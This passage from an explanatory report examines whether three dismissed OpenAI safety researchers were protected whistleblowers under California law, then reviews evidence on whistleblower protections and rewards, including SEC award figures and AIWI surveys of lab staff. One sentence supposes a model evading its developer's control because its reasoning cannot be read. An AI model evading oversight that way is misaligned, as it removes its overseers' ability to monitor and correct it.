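Concerns that the three raised with managers may qualify for protection, depending on what they said. Balesni spoke to a board member and a senior executive, who could be the right recipients. He and Korbak, who had investigated a serious incident, have a good argument that they were covered employees under SB 53. Wang's position is less certain, since managing a safety team's programmes may not count as being responsible for catastrophic risk. A general proposal for an industry-wide agreement looks more like advice on strategy than a report of danger. A warning that a particular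 model could evade OpenAI's control because nobody could read its reasoning would come closer to SB 53's definition. All three could rely on section 1102.5 if they had told a manager, on reasonable grounds, that the company was breaking the law, for example by misstating how well it could monitor its models, but none of their public accounts describes such a report.

Wang also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Signing it did not count as reporting to one of the recipients specified in SB 53, but California separately forbids employers to punish political activity, which might include signing the letter. OpenAI had endorsed the letter itself, so her signature would be a surprising reason to fire her.

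### The facts that would decide the case

Dismissal is clearly a harm, and OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about a proposal that Balesni discussed with a board member. If the three had made protected reports, the dispute would therefore be mostly about whether those reports caused their dismissal.

The timing partly supports them. OpenAI dismissed Balesni within about two months of his August proposal. Under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of some kinds of protected conduct, probably including reports under section 1102.5. But The Information published its article between the proposal and the dismissal, which gives OpenAI an innocent explanation for the timing of its investigation. A court would want to know when OpenAI first suspected the three, and whether they had been criticising the people who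 ordered the investigation.

The treatment of other employees could be stronger evidence. Security staff questioned people besides the three. If some of them had also used Signal with disappearing messages to discuss work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If the company had previously fired employees for the same conduct even though they had never criticised it, its explanation for firing the three would be much more convincing. The court would also look at whether the rule against Signal was in writing and whether managers used the app themselves.

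Neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use the deleted messages to show whether the researchers kept the company's secrets. OpenAI would carry the burden of proof at the second step, so the missing messages might hurt it more. It could argue that using an unapproved app was enough to justify dismissal, but it has said that this was not its only reason. It would probably need to produce evidence of the other violations it says it found, such as a confidential document that one of the researchers had sent. Records of Wang's access to the inbox, and of her request to have that access removed, could settle much of her case.

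### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Retaliation and ordinary discipline can look almost identical to outsiders. In either case the company cites a breach of policy, declines to give details, and praises open debate. A company that fired someone for leaking a secret cannot easily prove it in public without revealing more of the secret. It may also keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, or to protect colleagues who gave evidence. Dismissed employees can describe what their managers told them, but they may never have seen the evidence against them.

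Many former OpenAI employees point to the company's history. thezvi quotes one of them, Girish Sastry, saying that OpenAI offers vague explanations and expects people to forget. Its handling of the exit agreements is a good reason to doubt its assurances. But a pattern of dismissals among safety staff is harder to interpret. People who work with outside evaluators have more opportunities to break rules on sharing information, and people who distrust the company may be more willing to break them. The pattern could therefore appear even if OpenAI enforced its rules fairly. The public is also more likely to hear about a dismissed safety researcher than about a salesperson fired for the same leak.

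Clearer rules would make such disputes easier to judge. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the designs of its models. An Anthropic employee therefore knows in advance that they may answer METR's question about a failed safety test but may not explain a model's architecture. If OpenAI had published a rule like this before September, outsiders could at least have compared the researchers' accounts with it.

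### What an independent review could add

An independent reviewer could read the investigation file, the policies in force in September, the surviving messages and the records of earlier dismissals, and interview the people who made the decision. The reviewer could then publish a short finding, without any technical secrets, on whether the three broke a clear rule, whether the company had punished others for the same thing, and whether their safety work came up when managers discussed firing them. This finding would answer most of the House Democrats' questions.

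OpenAI has investigated a sensitive dismissal before. Woo and Palazzolo note that Altman regained his board seat in 2024 after an investigation led by the nonprofit board. A similar review of these dismissals would be more credible if the reviewer had no other business with OpenAI and the researchers could see and answer the evidence against them. METR could not conduct this review because its own dealings with Korbak are part of the dispute. None of the four November assessments includes such a review.

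Even a good review might not discover a manager's real motive, and it could not recover deleted messages. It would also lack a court's power to compel witnesses or order compensation. But it could take weeks instead of years and could clear the company as well as the researchers. OpenAI could also require someone outside the chain of command to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. Executives would lose some freedom to act quickly on a suspected leak, but they could still suspend the person's access to company systems while the reviewer examined the evidence.

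## Do protections and rewards lead people to report?

A government that wants employees of AI companies to report dangers can forbid the companies from punishing them, pay them for useful reports, or both. Almost all the evidence on whether this works comes from other industries, and much of it concerns people who had already decided to report. Researchers know a good deal about what happens to whistleblowers but much less about what would have persuaded their silent colleagues to report.

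### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

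The typical whistleblower was a middle-aged, well-educated insider at a large organisation. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last reports.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

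Many of the percentages are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers clearly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is between 57% and 67%. These ranges do not account for the small sample size. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the 95% confidence interval based on the 17 clear cases would run from about 39% to 73%.

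They were not a random sample of whistleblowers, and their fame probably distorts some of the results. Newspapers are more likely to cover someone who lost a job than someone whose manager fixed the problem, so the retaliation figure may be too high. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so the anonymity figure is probably too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Recent AI cases support this. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

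The sample also contains only people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data. Of the 18 whistleblowers for whom the sources were clear, 13 had feared retaliation but reported anyway. The sample leaves out people whom fear stopped from reporting, so the study cannot measure how many of them a better law would have persuaded.

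Besides fear of retaliation, some whistleblowers faced obstacles that a ban on retaliation would do little to address. At least 14 stood to lose social standing, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report.

### How reports move outward

In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 whistleblowers who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act over fraud against the government. Their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, according to Beri and Baker, although the act entitled them to 15–25% of whatever the government recovered. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

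The interviews show that people can act on principle even when money is available. But the interviewees described their own motives years later, and few people would volunteer that they reported fraud for the money. Like Beri and Baker, Kesselheim and colleagues did not interview employees who saw the same fraud and stayed silent.

In 2019, Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips published a study of 868 cases from a British whistleblowing advice line. They found that people generally raised a concern two or three times inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all, and tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. The sample may leave out employees whose first report worked, because people who call an advice line have probably already run into difficulty.

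AIWI found a similar pattern among whistleblowers in AI and technology. It wrote in a forum post that, in most of its cases, people raised the concern internally first and usually went outside the organisation after that failed. Of the six named people it followed, three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company concerned, and one won a legal victory but cannot find work.

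If most people first report problems inside the company, a law that protects only reports to a regulator, as the Dodd-Frank Act does, will protect many of them too late.

### Comparing people with and without rewards

To find out whether rewards work, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared people who could earn one with people who could not. Their 2010 study covered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where the government is a major customer and employees can often sue for a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

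Rewards may not explain all of this large difference, because they are not the only way health care differs from other industries. For example, its frauds may be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise. The study also included only frauds that came to light.

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different conditions. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Participants usually play for small sums and do not risk their careers, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size at a frontier lab.

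In a 2016 economic model by Yehonatan Givati, the best size for a reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both could be very large in AI. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the fine than financial regulators do, unless the fines are large enough. The reward should still be smaller than the fine. Otherwise, a company and an employee could agree to break the law, let the employee report it, and split the profit.

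The evidence on protection alone is weaker. Beri and Baker reason that if many whistleblowers feared retaliation, reducing that fear should produce more reports. This is plausible, but a law can reduce an employee's fear only if she knows about it and trusts it. Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and new protections together, so the number of reports made under it cannot show how much each contributed.

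### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC's programme is the main model for proposals to reward AI whistleblowers. Someone who voluntarily gives the agency original information can receive 10–30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), staff normally start from 30% when that would come to no more than $5 million. The agency can raise other awards if the person reported internally first, which is not required, and can cut awards for taking part in the wrongdoing or for unreasonable delay. It cut eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025.

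According to Beri and Baker, the SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The SEC would probably have collected some of that money without whistleblowers, since it also pays people who help with investigations it has already opened.

In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the latest with figures, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The table combines these figures with the yearly figures in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* and the numbers of recipients in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

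| Fiscal year | SEC enforcement actions | Tips | Total awards | Recipients | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 784 | 18,000 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 583 | 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 456 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Most of the programme's recipients get less than the average award. In August 2026, when the year's awards totalled $88 million, Wang calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the money, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The median Anthropic engineer earns more than $500,000 a year, according to pay figures Ganz and Koch cite. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn told Wang's outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers, that senior executives come forward because of large awards.

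Tips rose by half between 2023 and 2025 while total awards fell by 90%. A case can take years, so the awards in one year mostly reflect much older tips, and these figures don't show that people ignore rewards. The number of tips is also a poor measure of how many people are reporting, because two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before.

### Weak claims and mixed motives

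Those two prolific correspondents illustrate a common objection, that a reward will bury an agency in bad tips. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. Their argument, which comes from Givati, is easiest to follow with some algebra. Let F be the fine, q the chance that a company pays it after breaking the law, and r the chance that a company pays it after obeying the law, because investigators believed a false report. Breaking the law raises the expected fine by

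(q − r) × F

and a company that cares only about money will break the law whenever it gains more than this. Suppose the fine is $100 million and q is 30%. If r is 1%, the law deters any offence worth less than $29 million. If r is 20%, it deters only offences worth less than $10 million, because the company will probably be fined almost as often for obeying. Ten thousand false tips that investigators discard leave r where it was.

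Sifting tips takes up investigators' time. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC had 30 to 50 people for this work, or 540 to 900 tips each at the 2025 volume. The SEC can permanently bar someone who submits three or more frivolous claims for an award. It barred five people in 2025 and denied awards to 275. The problem may grow, since whistleblower lawyers say artificial intelligence is leading to a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), though the SEC's own total did not rise in 2026.

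An AI office would have fewer insiders to hear from. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI's Karl Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide could see the most serious problems at the labs, and that perhaps dozens of them would ever need to blow the whistle. The office could read every insider's report closely if it could separate those reports from everyone else's.

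Critics also worry that rewards weaken people's moral motives for reporting. An engineer who would have reported a danger out of duty might hesitate if she expected her colleagues to assume she wanted the money. Wallmeier's review found conflicting experimental evidence. The drug company whistleblowers said they had moral motives despite the money on offer, but the study would not have included anyone who stayed silent because of the prospect of payment.

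Beri and Baker's cases don't settle the matter either, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Money might have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and did not work for Madoff. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right for employees who face a large loss, since a person can be motivated by principle and still be unable to afford the loss. A government could also let people decline the money.

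### Paying for a warning when there is no fine

The SEC can already pay an employee who shows that an AI lab misled its investors, if the case ends in large enough sanctions, but it cannot pay one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Even a whistleblower who wins an award may not be paid. In 2025, one who had greatly helped an investigation received nothing from an award because the SEC had not yet collected any money in the case.

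Even where AI law provides for fines, they may be too small to fund large rewards. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30% of sanctions, but only when the sanctions exceed $1 million, so a California programme that copied its rule would pay nothing for a single violation. Without that threshold, the largest possible award would be $300,000. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million for the largest companies, and 30% of that would be €4.5 million, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive offers no rewards.

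A whistleblower programme based on fines depends on how often officials impose them. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained $1.1 billion in 2026, down from $4.9 billion in 2023, and that fewer than 7% of its stand-alone cases were against listed companies or their subsidiaries. An engineer deciding whether to report, and risk several million dollars in equity, would have to guess what a future administration will enforce.

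Rewards set as a percentage of the sanctions collected also create a timing problem, because they pay more for a large offence than for one stopped early. The most valuable AI report would come before anyone was hurt. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, but this only partly corrects the problem.

A government could instead pay whistleblowers from a fund financed by taxes or a levy on large developers, rather than by fines. It would then need another way to set the amount. The value of preventing a disaster is hard to estimate, and officials might overpay for dramatic predictions. Replacing the whistleblower's lost salary and equity for a fixed period would be simpler, because an accountant can measure the loss. The office could pay only after its own experts confirmed the danger. Because this would compensate people without making them rich, it should attract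 fewer speculative claims than a percentage of fines would, but it might also give senior executives less reason to report.

Beri and Baker designed their office to detect breaches of AI rules, so it does not solve this problem. They recommend introducing rewards gradually, since a sudden, very generous programme could give companies a reason to resist audits and other regulation. They would also consider limiting payments to auditors, whose job is already to find violations.

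### What AI staff know and trust

A reward or legal right can't encourage people to report if they don't know about it. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme started slowly, possibly for this reason. They recommend publicity, mandatory training and free advice for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

AIWI has surveyed staff at frontier labs about whistleblowing. Koch described early results to The Cognitive Revolution shortly after the "Publish Your Policies" campaign began in July 2025. 55% of respondents did not know their company had a whistleblowing policy, though the company claimed to have one. The vast majority had received no training, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would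 understand a report or act on it.

The last result matches what held back many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study, and it suggests that protection from dismissal would not be enough. Respondents strongly supported having one dedicated place to report, and some said they would not approach the government unless they knew whom to contact.

These figures may be unreliable, however. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network and later made a public call for responses. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or who answer its appeal, may distrust their employers more than most. They probably also know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so awareness across the labs could be even lower. Koch reported percentages without the number of respondents, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20 or 110 out of 200.

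*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a more recent study, which found that 82% of AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns because they fear for their reputations. "AI workers" could include many people outside frontier labs. Someone who says nothing in front of colleagues might also still report a danger by writing to a manager afterwards.

AIWI has since developed a further survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, which protects respondents but makes it harder to prove that they are genuine. To screen out impostors, AIWI asks about details that only lab staff should know and looks for inconsistent answers. It promises to collect no metadata,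 but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These statements seem to conflict, and employees worried about being identified might reasonably ask AIWI to explain them.

The labs could run a better survey themselves, because they can reach every employee and know how many did not reply. Staff would have to believe their answers were anonymous, so an outside body would probably need to collect them.
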